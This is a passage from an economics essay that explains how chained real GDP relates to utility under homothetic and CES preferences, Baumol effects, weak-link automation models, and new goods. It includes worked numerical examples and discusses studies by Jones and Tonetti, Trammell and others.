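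With more than two periods, every cycle of comparisons must meet a similar condition. *Positively-homogeneous Konüs-Divisia indices and their applications to demand analysis and forecasting* (Klemashev and Shananin, 2015) compares this test for homothetic utility with a more general test of whether any well-behaved utility function, homothetic or not, could explain the purchases. Randomly chosen groups of goods usually passed the general test but very rarely passed the homothetic one.

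The general test is easy to pass in a growing economy. Choices can conflict only if the bundles people could afford at two different times overlap, and growth keeps moving the budget beyond its old range. Consumers' purchases can therefore look perfectly rational and still give no reason to believe that real GDP measures their utility. The rare passes among random groups of goods don't prove that consumer spending as a whole fails, because a random group may leave out close substitutes for the goods in it.

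### What constant shares add

If homothetic preferences are enough, the advantage of Cobb-Douglas is that the weights are known in advance. A forecaster can calculate utility growth from today's shares and the future quantities alone. Diewert calls the matching price index handy for statisticians because it can use last period's shares, so it needs current prices but no current spending data. Diewert adds that constant shares are unlikely in practice.

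If preferences are homothetic but not Cobb-Douglas, a good's current expenditure share can be a poor guide to how a large change in its quantity affects utility. Suppose a good has a 1% share, and its quantity rises a trillionfold while other quantities stay the same. Starting from the same prices, quantities and shares, the effect depends on how easily the good replaces others. Under Cobb-Douglas preferences, utility rises by 32%. If the good replaces others as easily as pears replaced apples in the earlier example, its share rises to almost the entire budget and utility rises by a factor of about 100 million. If it is a poor substitute for other goods, utility may rise by only 1%.

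Someone measuring past growth has less need for constant shares, because the data show how the shares moved. The Fisher index even gives the exact change in utility for one family of homothetic preferences with changing shares. In this family, the square of utility is a sum of products of quantities taken in pairs:

f² = Σ Σ aᵢₖqᵢqₖ, with aᵢₖ = aₖᵢ

The proof Diewert gives is short. Under these preferences, the price of good i divided by total spending is Σ aᵢₖqₖ / f², where the sum runs over k. Using this to replace the prices in the two basic indices gives

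Laspeyres = B / f₀²

Paasche = f₁² / B

where B is the same double sum with one quantity in each pair from the first year and the other from the second. Multiplying the two indices cancels B and leaves (f₁/f₀)². The Fisher index is the square root of this product, so it equals f₁/f₀, the growth factor of utility. Nobody needs to estimate the coefficients aᵢₖ, however many there are. With two goods and only the cross term, f is the square root of q₁q₂, the Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents. That is why the Fisher index was exact in the first brass example.

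The family is also flexible, meaning that for any smooth homothetic utility function, some member of the family closely approximates it near a given point. Statisticians who chain Fisher indices therefore do not assume constant shares. Their figures measure utility well under the much weaker assumption that preferences are homothetic, though real consumers violate this too.

### Constant elasticity is a broader idea than constant shares

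The discussion under Wentworth's essay contained another mistake about Cobb-Douglas. In Wentworth's original version of the apples-and-brass economy, the price of brass fell tenfold but consumption rose only fivefold. A commenter argued that people's tastes must have changed, because otherwise they would have bought ten times as much. Wentworth replied that this assumed a constant elasticity of substitution, and that Cobb-Douglas was the only utility function with that property.

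The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. If brass becomes 1% cheaper relative to apples and people then buy 2% more brass per apple, the elasticity is 2. Economists have a whole family of functions with constant elasticity of substitution, known as CES functions:

U = (ax₁ʳ + bx₂ʳ)^(1/r)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − r), and each value of r below 1 gives a different function. As r approaches zero, the elasticity approaches one and the function becomes Cobb-Douglas. With r = ½ and equal weights, the elasticity is 2 and the function describes the preferences for apples and pears above. As r falls towards minus infinity, the elasticity approaches zero and people want the goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. According to Diewert, a 1961 article by Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow popularised this family of functions as a description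 of production. With three or more goods the family is restrictive, because every pair must have the same elasticity.

Wentworth was right that tastes need not have changed, and the elasticity need not have changed either. A CES function with an elasticity of 0.70 fits the example exactly, because a tenfold fall in relative price raises relative consumption by 10 to the power of 0.70, or five times. Under that function, utility rises by a factor of 1.95, the same figure that continuous chaining gave for this economy.

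Constant elasticity does not guarantee homothetic preferences. Baqaee and Burstein use a version of CES in which the share of each good depends on income as well as relative prices. With an elasticity of one, relative prices no longer affect the shares, but the shares of some goods still rise and others fall as people get richer. Constant shares therefore require both an elasticity of one and homothetic preferences.

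### People with different or changing tastes

The argument so far assumes a single consumer. A population behaves like one consumer if everyone has the same homothetic preferences, because at given prices everyone buys goods in the same proportions. Even then, total real consumption doesn't measure distribution. It can rise while some people lose, because a dollar of spending counts equally whoever spends it.

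If people's tastes differ, real consumption may not track anyone's utility, even if each person's preferences are homothetic. An example is an economy of two people with equal incomes, one of whom buys only apples and the other only brass.

1. The apple harvest doubles. Apples have a 50% share of spending, so real consumption rises by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.5, or 1.41.
2. Income shifts until the apple buyer has only 20% of the total. Prices change, but both people consume what they did before, so real consumption does not change.
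3. The harvest returns to its original size. Apples now have a 20% share, so real consumption falls only to 0.87 of its previous level.
4. Incomes become equal again, and consumption stays the same.

Both people end up with what they had at the start, but chained real consumption is 23% higher. Economists call this path dependence. People in real economies don't have such extreme tastes, and the error is smaller when tastes are more alike.

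Economists can treat a population as one consumer under a weaker condition, named after W. M. Gorman. *Gorman revisited* gives a form in which a person's utility is their budget minus a personal amount, divided by a price index shared by everyone. An extra dollar then goes to the same goods whoever receives it, so moving income between people does not change total demand. This solves the problem with the apple and brass buyers but doesn't make real GDP equal utility, because the single consumer generally has preferences that are not homothetic if the personal amounts are not zero.

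Trammell notes that path dependence disappears for every possible course of technology only if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. In *On the path-dependence of economic growth*, Bellaïche (2010) derives a necessary and sufficient condition for cases where the range of possible economies is narrower. For instance, if technology always raised the output of every good in the same proportion, real GDP would be free of path dependence under any preferences. Such restrictions help little in judging a technological revolution, because it changes some goods much more than others.

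Reddy and Plener (2006), in *The Choice of Index Number*, use the same mathematics to prove more broadly that a continuously chained index is free of path dependence if and only if it is based on one fixed standard of value. When people disagree about what is valuable, no index can match all of their standards at once, so someone has to decide whose standard counts or how to combine them. Economists who assume identical homothetic preferences avoid that decision by assuming that people don't disagree.

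Tastes also have to stay the same over time. The commenter who thought that tastes had changed in Wentworth's example estimated growth by fitting a Cobb-Douglas function to each year separately. The exponent on apples was a half in the first year and two-thirds in the second. Utility rose from 3 to 5.13, which the commenter took to be real growth of 71%. But if the unit of brass had been half the size, the brass quantities would have doubled and the same calculation would have given 52%. With fixed exponents, the choice of unit cancels out. Baqaee and Burstein explain that no calculation comparing utility across different tastes can do better, because people choose between goods, not between sets of tastes, so we can't tell from their choices whether they are better off with the old tastes or the new ones. They get around this by applying one set of tastes, normally the latest, to both dates.

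### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Even under ideal conditions, growth in utility does not measure how much better off people feel. In the first brass example, U rises from 3 to 9.49, a factor of 3.16. U² rises from 9 to 90, a factor of 10, and the logarithm of U roughly doubles, from 1.10 to 2.25. All three functions rank every bundle in the same order. A person with any of them would therefore make the same purchases at any prices, so spending data cannot show which function is right.

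Utility is ordinal when only the ranking of bundles has meaning, and cardinal when the sizes of differences have meaning too. Prices and purchases provide only ordinal information. The utility whose growth equals real GDP growth is the version with constant returns to scale, in which doubling the quantity of every good doubles utility. Trammell stresses that this is just a way of ranking bundles and does not imply that people enjoy life twice as much. The starting level is also arbitrary. Diewert notes that economists usually set first-period utility equal to first-period spending, so utility in the brass example would rise from 6 to 18.97.

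This is a serious limit for comparisons over long periods. Suppose everyone has the same homothetic preferences and real consumption per person grows by 3% every year. If felt well-being is proportional to U, the yearly gain keeps growing. If it is proportional to the logarithm of U, the yearly gain is constant. If it is proportional to −1/U, the yearly gain shrinks towards zero. The real GDP figures are identical in all three cases. We can use them to establish that people in 2020 could afford bundles they preferred to those of 1960, but not whether life improved more before 1990 or after.

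Erdil suggested gambles as a way to learn more, following the mathematician John von Neumann's approach to utility. Take three dates, each better to live in than the one before, and ask people to choose between living at the middle date for certain and a gamble between the other two. Then adjust the chance of the best date until they are indifferent. If they are indifferent when that chance is 70%, the middle date lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best:

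(u₂ − u₁) / (u₃ − u₁) = 0.7

This would give the relative sizes of the two improvements, which prices cannot do. But nobody can offer such a gamble, and another commenter pointed out that the answers would depend on people's very inaccurate ideas of life in the past. People would also need to know who they would be at each date, since a randomly chosen American of 1960 and someone in their own social position that year could have had very different lives.

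## When some goods become cheap and others do not

When one good becomes much cheaper than the others, its share of spending stays constant only if the elasticity of substitution is one. With a higher elasticity, people buy so much more of the good that they spend more on it. With a lower elasticity, they buy more of it but spend less. The same invention can therefore multiply real GDP by 3 or by 50, depending on how willing people are to substitute the cheaper good for others.

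### One invention in three economies

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, each worker can produce one crate of apples or one unit of brass a day. The wage is $1 a day, and competition keeps prices equal to labour costs, so both goods cost $1. Everyone has the same CES preferences, with equal weights on the two goods. Half of all spending goes to each good, so 50 workers grow apples and 50 make brass. Then someone invents a process that lets one worker make 100 units of brass a day. The price of brass falls to one cent a unit, while apples still cost $1 a crate.

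The new expenditure shares follow from the CES function, U = (½x₁ʳ + ½x₂ʳ)^(1/r). Setting the ratio of marginal utilities equal to the ratio of prices, and writing ε for the elasticity 1/(1 − r), gives

x₁ / x₂ = (p₂ / p₁)^ε

Multiplying both sides by p₁/p₂ turns quantities into spending:

p₁x₁ / p₂x₂ = (p₁ / p₂)^(1−ε)

Let brass be good 1. Its relative price has fallen by a factor of 100. If ε is 0.5, spending on brass relative to apples falls by a factor of 10, the square root of 100, so people spend $9.09 on brass and $90.91 on apples. If ε is 1, the exponent is zero and the shares don't change. If ε is 2, people spend 100 times as much on brass as on apples. Workers move between the two industries as spending does, because total income is still $100.

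| Elasticity | Brass share of spending | Brass output | Apple output | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 18 times as high | 1.8 times as high | 3.3 times as high |
| 1 | 50% | 100 times as high | unchanged | 10 times as high |
| 2 | 99% | 198 times as high | 98% lower | 50.5 times as high |

The last column assumes continuous chaining. CES preferences of this kind are homothetic, so chained real GDP grows by exactly the same factor as utility. If productivity in brass rises by a factor of A, that factor is

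(½A^(ε−1) + ½)^(1/(ε−1))

which becomes the square root of A as ε approaches 1. Larger inventions pull the three economies much further apart.

| Productivity gain in brass | Real GDP at ε = 0.5 | Real GDP at ε = 1 | Real GDP at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.31 | 3.16 | 5.5 |
| 100 times | 3.31 | 10 | 50.5 |
| 10,000 times | 3.92 | 100 | 5,000.5 |
| 1,000,000 times | 3.99 | 1,000 | 500,000.5 |

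At an elasticity of 0.5, real GDP can never rise more than fourfold. The utility function is 2/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂), which is 50 at the start. Once brass is practically unlimited, 1/x₁ is close to zero and utility is about twice the number of crates of apples. Almost all 100 workers now grow apples, so utility approaches 200. Having plenty of brass doubles utility, and moving the brass workers into apples doubles it again.

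The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, ε. For a good that starts with half of spending, the ceiling is 2^(1/(1 − ε)), which is 2 at an elasticity of zero, 2.7 at 0.3 and 1,024 at 0.9. One commenter on Wentworth's essay compared the puzzle to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up. The formula for real GDP is the same as Amdahl's law when the elasticity is zero.

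Real GDP can therefore depend more on how widely productivity improves than on how fast it improves in one good. If workers became four times as productive at making both goods, real GDP would rise fourfold at any elasticity. At an elasticity of 0.5, no advance in brass alone could raise real GDP more than fourfold.

### Wentworth and Erdil on transformed goods

Wentworth held that real GDP growth mostly tracks the goods that technology has transformed least. Erdil replied that it weights each change by its value to consumers. The three economies help settle this disagreement.

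Wentworth's claim holds if statisticians value both years' output at the final prices, as Wentworth does in the main calculation. The original output of 50 crates and 50 units of brass is then worth $50.50, and the new output is worth $100 whatever the elasticity. Measured output grows by a factor of 1.98 in all three economies, although utility rises 3.3-fold in one and 50.5-fold in another.

With chaining, how much real GDP growth reflects the transformed good, brass, depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, brass soon dominates both spending and growth. As Erdil pointed out in the discussion, if demand for a good is elastic enough, real GDP growth mostly reflects that good, however far its price falls. At an elasticity of 0.5, brass's share of spending shrinks towards zero as its price falls, so real GDP growth approaches the rate of productivity growth in the apple industry.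 Wentworth's condition that the price must fall by more than consumption rises is, in this economy, the same as an elasticity below one.

Erdil also challenged Wentworth to write down a model in which the growth curve looks almost the same with and without a revolution. The low-elasticity economy comes close. A hundredfold advance in brass over sixty years produces average growth of 2.0% a year, and a millionfold advance produces 2.3%, so it would be hard to tell from the curve which had happened. At an elasticity of 2, the rates are 6.8% and 24%.

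Either advance would still be easy to tell from no advance, because brass initially accounted for half of spending. If it had accounted for 2%, even unlimited productivity in making brass would have raised real GDP by only 4%, and an observer could easily have missed the transformation.

The weights still measure welfare correctly in all three economies. People with an elasticity of 0.5 would rather have five times as much of both goods than a millionfold advance in brass. Erdil is therefore right about what the advance is worth. Wentworth is also right that the curve contains little information about its size when elasticities are low.

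Erdil's counterexample, the 2058 wine, was awkward because we can't infer what a buyer would pay for a bottle from its infinite production cost today. After Wentworth raised this objection, Erdil substituted a spacecraft that operates on the surface of Mars. People already pay for such spacecraft, and if their cost fell by a factor of a billion, the benefit to consumers might be far smaller than a billionfold.

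An opinion article in the Gulf Times restates Wentworth's side as a general rule: "The more powerful a technology, the more rapidly it disappears from measured GDP." One example is a drug whose price falls towards production cost when the patent expires. But chained real GDP keeps what the drug contributed while its share was larger. The article also cites the economist Martin Feldstein's observation that the telecommunications sector's share of GDP hardly changed while telephones improved enormously. A good with a constant share keeps its full weight, so this example supports Erdil, as long as statisticians record the improvement.

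### The Baumol effect

The invention doesn't make apple growing less efficient, but a crate of apples now costs as much as 100 units of brass. The economist William Baumol described the same process in services. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying concerts, a growing share of spending goes to activities whose productivity hardly improves, and aggregate growth slows.

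The slowdown can be large. Suppose productivity in brass grows by 7% a year, productivity in apple growing never improves, and the elasticity is 0.5. Real GDP growth starts at 3.5% a year, because brass accounts for half of spending. After 68 years, brass is 100 times cheaper and its share of spending has fallen to 9%, so GDP growth has fallen to 0.6%, even though brass productivity is still growing by 7% a year. With an elasticity of 2, GDP growth would have risen to 6.9%.

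American data fit the low-elasticity pattern. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2008) used industry accounts for 1948–2001 and found that relative prices rose and relative real output fell in technologically stagnant industries. Outside manufacturing, hours and employment tended to grow more slowly in industries with faster technical progress, as in the example, where the number of brass workers falls from 50 to 9. The shift towards stagnant industries reduced overall productivity growth.

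Computers fit the pattern less neatly. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the share of business income that goes to owners of information technology as payment for its use rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Since the 1970s, the number of transistors on a chip has risen 50-million-fold. Jones and Tonetti interpret the fall in the share since 2000 as evidence of an elasticity below one. The earlier rise doesn't fit a constant elasticity below one, because computers were getting cheaper then too. Either the elasticity changed, or businesses kept finding new uses for computers, and those uses raised the share while falling prices lowered it.

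### Cheaper goods or richer people

A rising share of spending on services does not by itself establish that the elasticity is below one. People may also spend more on services because they are richer, whatever happens to prices. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separate the two causes with a version of CES in which each good has its own income parameter. For services (s) and manufactured goods (m), relative spending follows

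ln(spendingₛ / spendingₘ) = constant + (1 − ε) ln(pₛ / pₘ) + (1 − ε)(h − 1) ln C

where C is real consumption and h is the income parameter for services, with the parameter for manufactured goods set to 1. The middle term is the effect of prices and the last term the effect of income. If h is also 1, the last term disappears and preferences are homothetic.

Comin and colleagues first estimated this equation using 60,925 observations of urban American households between 1999 and 2010. A household's spending and local prices can move together for reasons unrelated to its preferences, such as a regional boom, so the researchers used price movements in other regions, and households' annual income in place of their recorded quarterly spending. The estimated elasticity was 0.26 in the simplest version and between 0.20 and 0.33 in the others. When an average household's total spending rose by 10%,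 its spending on food at home rose by about 4%, on manufactured goods by 8% and on services by 12%.

They then applied the same method to employment in 39 countries since the Second World War, with an average of 42 years of data for each. The elasticity was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.69. It was 0.25 for the rich countries of the OECD and 0.63 for the others. If a sector starts with half of spending, unlimited productivity there could multiply real GDP by at most 2.6 with an elasticity of 0.26, or 5.0 with an elasticity of 0.57.

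Those estimates apply to three very broad sectors. People substitute much more readily between narrowly defined goods, such as two kinds of telephone, so an invention can draw spending from its closest substitutes even if its sector's share of total spending is falling.

Income mattered more than prices. Within countries, prices alone accounted for only 2% of the changes that the model predicts in agricultural employment relative to manufacturing, and for 27% of the changes in services relative to manufacturing. Prices and incomes often moved together, so some of the variation could be due to either. Even when Comin and colleagues attribute all of this shared variation to prices, they attribute at least 73% of the change to income. An earlier study by Timo Boppart, which used only two sectors and a different form of preferences, found that income and prices played roughly equal roles in the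 United States.

In the dispute between Wentworth and Erdil, the low elasticities favour Wentworth, since they are the condition for transformed goods to lose weight in real GDP growth. The income effects weaken Erdil's defence of real GDP as a measure of welfare, because they mean that preferences are not homothetic. Either low elasticities or income effects can produce the Baumol effect. Aggregate growth slows whenever spending moves towards goods whose output grows slowly, whether because those goods have become relatively expensive or because people have become rich enough to want more of them.

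### Tasks as weak links

Economists who study automation apply the same mathematics to production, with tasks in place of goods. Making a car requires welding, painting, design and management, and a factory cannot make up for bad welding with more design. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, every task is essential, and output depends most on the tasks that people do worst. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls these tasks weak links. An extreme case is the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 because of a faulty rubber seal. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that a desk computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, while its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones,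 2026) explains that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

These models usually have a single final good, so no choice of price weights can distort their growth rates. When GDP rises slowly in them, people really do have only slightly more to consume.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) built the model on which much of the later work rests. In a simple version, machines perform a fraction β of all tasks and people perform the rest. Capital K is spread evenly over the automated tasks and labour L over the others. If the elasticity is 0.5 and every machine and worker is equally productive, output is

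Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²/L)

Adding capital without automating more tasks soon stops raising output. Even with unlimited capital, output is only L/(1 − β)². If β is one half, that is 4L, the same ceiling as in the brass economy and for the same reason.

Automating another task lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which reduces (1 − β)²/L, but spreads machines more thinly, which increases β²/K. If firms automate 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, and investment keeps capital growing in line with output, economic growth can settle at about 2% a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones used this mechanism to explain how automation could continue for more than a century without speeding up growth.

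### How much growth came from automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, machines and workers can also improve at different rates in every task. Firms switch a task to machines when machines become the cheaper option. At the moment of the switch the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because the machines then improve faster than the people would have done. Productivity growth in the model is

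TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

Jones and Tonetti put the baseline for American private business between 1950 and 2023 at −0.1% a year or lower, and the capital share at 35%. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. Together these figures give the observed TFP growth of about 1.2% a year.

They then asked what would have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but firms had automated no new tasks after 1950. The capital share, which was actually 42% in 2023, would have fallen to nearly zero, as the brass share does in the low-elasticity economy. At least 87% of the TFP growth would not have happened.

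This result could explain why American growth has been so smooth, which the method of calculating real GDP cannot. Each wave of technology took a smaller share of spending as it became cheap, but machines kept taking over new tasks, so the fast-improving part of the economy never disappeared.

However, the 87% figure is sensitive to the assumptions and data behind it. Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3. At 0.1 the loss is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, which is more than all the growth that occurred. Their record of which tasks firms had automated comes from OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches and summarises sources. It listed tasks and estimated how automated each one was in each year, with the overall share rising from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation actually advanced half as fast, the estimated minimum gap between machines and workers drops from 3.6 points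 to 0.1, and the case for automation as the main source of growth largely disappears.

### What unlimited productivity in some tasks would add

The same framework gives a simple formula for an extreme case. Suppose a group of tasks accounts for a share s of GDP, and machines become infinitely productive at all of them. In the CES formula, output raised to the power r is a sum with one term for each task. With an elasticity below one, r is negative, so the terms for the infinitely productive tasks fall to zero. The other terms made up a fraction 1 − s of the sum. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

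(1 / (1 − s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which is about 2% of GDP, and to all tasks that people could do remotely at a computer, which they estimate at a third of GDP.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | GDP rises 0.7% | GDP rises 2% | GDP rises 6% |
| All cognitive work (33% of GDP) | GDP rises 14% | GDP rises 50% | GDP rises 238% |

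At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited cognitive work would produce a one-time GDP gain of a little under 20%. US GDP now grows by about that much in less than a decade.

This result depends heavily on the condition that nothing else changes. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do the cognitive work are counted as producing nothing afterwards. In the brass economy, it would give a ceiling of 2 instead of 4 because it leaves out the workers who move into apples. If all the released workers and machines moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them, the exponent would be 1/(1 − ε), and GDP would rise by 78% instead of under 20%. Not all accountants can become electricians, so the true figure would lie between the two, and it would be closer to 78% the longer people had to retrain.

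The elasticity is uncertain too. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on studies of substitution between capital and labour. One survey of this literature gave 0.3, and two recent studies found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because the studies also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use 0.5, which comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that some estimates are above one. If the elasticity were above one, there would be no weak links, and unlimited productivity in a single task would make output unlimited. All these estimates come from ordinary changes in prices and wages, so applying them to a millionfold fall in cost is an extrapolation.

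### How quickly the weak links go

Over longer periods, the results depend more on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks than on how much they improve at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti simulate two cases. If automation continues as it has in American business as a whole, growth rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. If people remain essential to some tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year.

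*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint and AI researchers generally do not. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) takes the optimists' side. It cites 13% growth in 2040 as the fastest of Jones's scenarios but predicts at least 30%, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to arrive sooner.

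Economists can accept weak links and still expect fast growth. Korinek and colleagues keep the elasticity at 0.5 in all three scenarios for the United States and vary how much work AI takes over, how widely firms use it and how much it helps with each task. In the first scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3% higher in the second and 32% higher in the third, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

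## New goods and limited wants: how growth can slow while people gain

Weak links slow growth because some goods or tasks stay scarce while others become cheap. New goods can also slow growth, even when no existing good has become scarcer. People may spend much of their income on a newly invented good. If its output then grows slowly, real GDP growth falls, although everyone may be much better off than they would be without the invention.

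### Why richer people buy a different mix

Rich and poor people divide their budgets differently even when they face the same prices, which they would not do if their preferences were homothetic. In Trammell's example, Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than someone who is starving.

One reason is that people can get only limited satisfaction from any one good. Suppose the utility from c units of a good is c/(1 + c), and total utility is the sum over all goods. One unit gives a utility of 0.5, ten units give 0.91, and no quantity gives more than 1. A person with these preferences chooses between small amounts of two goods and a larger amount of one.

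| | Utility of the mixed bundle | Utility of the single-good bundle | Preferred bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 of each good, or 1 of the first good only | 0.18 | 0.50 | Single good |
| The same bundles, 100 times as large | 1.82 | 0.99 | Mixed |

Multiplying both bundles by 100 reverses the person's choice, because people want enough of one good when they are poor and variety when they are rich. Homothetic preferences rule out this reversal.

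Because utility is only a ranking, the ceiling of 1 has meaning only through how people trade one good against another. Someone who has ten units of food and one string quartet performance has a utility of 1.41, and would refuse to give up the performance even for unlimited food. Trammell's talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare* illustrates limited wants with a society whose only consumption good is horses. A thousand more horses would not give its people music or antibiotics.

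### A new good that slows growth

*The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) works through an economy with a fixed population and two goods. Everyone has the utility function

U = ln x₁ + x₂

The marginal utility of good 1 is 1/x₁, which falls as people get more of it, while the marginal utility of good 2 is always 1. At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows by 2% a year until each person has one unit in year 0. That year, a technological advance automates the production of good 1 and makes good 2 possible. Productivity then grows as follows, with continuous compounding.

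| | Productivity growth, good 1 | Productivity growth, good 2 | Real GDP growth | Real GDP growth if good 2 had never existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 2% | – | 2% | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After year 14 | 100% | 0% | 1.5% | 100% |

Between years 0 and 14, the two goods cost the same, and a second unit of good 1 would add less utility than a unit of good 2. People therefore keep buying one unit of good 1, and all the extra capacity goes into good 2. By year 14 the economy can make about 67 units per person, so each person has 1 unit of good 1 and about 66 of good 2.

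After year 14, good 1 becomes cheaper very quickly. The ratio of prices equals the ratio of marginal utilities, so p₁/p₂ = 1/x₁, which means that

p₁x₁ = p₂

People spend as much on good 1 as one unit of good 2 costs, however cheap good 1 becomes, and its share of spending stays at 1/67. The quantity of good 1 grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, which multiplies it by 2.7 every year. Real GDP grows by only 100%/67, or 1.5% a year, which is slower than before automation.

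Yet people are better off with good 2 at every date after year 0. In year 14 their utility is about 66. Without good 2, they would have 67 units of good 1 and a utility of ln 67, or about 4.2. From then on utility rises by 1 a year in both economies, so the economy without good 2 never catches up, even though it grows by 100% a year and the other by 1.5%.

Good 2 slows real GDP growth because it takes over most of spending and then stops improving. The familiar complaint that statisticians miss the benefit of a new product on the day it goes on sale does not apply here, because good 2 arrives at exactly the price at which people want none of it and so brings no benefit that day. If the utility from good 1 had a ceiling, good 1's share of spending could shrink so fast that real GDP growth fell to zero even while output of good 1 grew without bound.

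### Food and string quartets

In an example from Trammell's 2026 essay, an economy at first produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by 1% a year once it is more than negligible. Food output continues to grow by 5%. The utility from both goods has a ceiling.

The utility function c/(1 + c) belongs to the family that Trammell uses. In the table, each person has ten units of food and one quartet performance in year 0, shortly after quartets appear.

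| | Real GDP growth with quartets | Utility with quartets | Real GDP growth with food only | Utility with food only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 2.0% | 1.41 | 5% | 0.91 |
| Year 50 | 1.1% | 1.61 | 5% | 0.99 |
| Year 100 | 1.0% | 1.73 | 5% | 1.00 |

The marginal utility of food is 1/(1 + c)², so it falls quickly as food becomes plentiful. By year 50, food makes up only 3% of spending, so its 5% growth hardly affects the average. Growth approaches 1%, the growth rate of quartets. No quantity of food could give people without quartets the utility that people with quartets already have in year 0.

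Trammell extends the example to a long list of possible goods, with the first growing by 5% a year, the second by 5/2%, the third by 5/3%, and so on. If people invent the first n goods, long-run growth is 5/n%. Each further invention makes people better off but lowers growth.

Even here, the three correlations that make GDP look reliable would hold. Richer countries would have more of every good. Bad harvests and recessions would reduce both GDP and living standards, and over a century both would rise.

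The example works only if output of later inventions grows more slowly than output of earlier ones, and for many inventions it does not. Output of semiconductors, for instance, has grown much faster than output of concerts. Trammell gives two reasons why variety might still slow growth. A fixed number of researchers must divide their effort among more goods, so each good improves more slowly. And if producers learn mainly by producing, they may improve slowly at making a new good while it is still expensive and they make little of it. Neither reason shows that new goods slow growth on balance, and a new good that improves unusually fast would raise growth.

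### Infinite productivity and constant growth

The argument also works without slow-growing goods. Trammell's most extreme model has an endless line of goods, numbered continuously from zero upwards, and producers become infinitely productive at each in turn. At time t, every good numbered up to t is free, and people consume unlimited amounts of it. A good numbered t + i costs i, so its price falls to zero as t approaches its number.

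Each good gives a utility of 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is its quantity, so no good can give more than 1. A person has a budget of ¼ to spend on the goods that are not yet free. Marginal utility is e⁻ˣ, and the person buys each good until marginal utility per unit of money is the same for all of them:

e⁻ˣ / i = λ, so x = −ln(λi)

Total spending on the goods is 1/(4λ²). This must equal ¼, so λ = 1 and x = −ln i. People therefore buy only goods with i below 1, because the first unit of any good further from becoming free costs more than it is worth to them.

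Since total spending is ¼, a good's share is 4 times its price times its quantity, or −4i ln i. Its quantity grows at the rate −1/(i ln i). Multiplying the two gives

−4i ln i × −1/(i ln i) = 4

Every good that people are buying contributes equally to growth, whatever its price. Adding up these contributions over all goods with i between 0 and 1 gives a constant growth rate of 4, or 400% per unit of time. The unit is arbitrary. If it is 200 years, real GDP grows 2% a year forever.

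Trammell uses books as an example. Anyone can open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so productivity at copying it is already effectively infinite. But readers spend their money on new books, and the abundance of old ones no longer affects the growth rate.

How much people gain in this model depends on the prices used to value the gain. Free goods give a utility of t and paid goods give another ½, so total utility is t + ½. At time 0, a person with budget m could reach a utility of √m, so reaching time 1's utility of 1.5 would have taken a budget of 2.25, nine times the original. At the prices of time 1, the gain is infinite, because the free goods alone give more utility than people had at time 0, and a person could match that earlier living standard with no money. Chained real GDP grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, over the same period, which matches neither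 figure.

Trammell tentatively suggests that something like this explains why growth in the most advanced economies has been nearly constant since birth rates fell. Before then, world output grew mainly because more people consumed the same few necessities. Since then, it has grown mainly through new kinds of goods, and people have kept shifting their spending to those that were still scarce.

### Adding the quartets and taking them away

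If the quartets disappeared after a century, people would have the same food as if quartets had never existed, but real GDP would be much lower. This is because quartets would have reduced the weight on food while food output was growing, and their disappearance would count as a fall in output.

The utility function from Trammell's earlier example makes the arithmetic simplest. If good 1 is food and good 2 is quartets, quartets' share of spending is x₂/(1 + x₂), whatever the quantity of food.

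| | Food | Quartets | Chained real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Quartets arrive | 1 | 66 | 67 |
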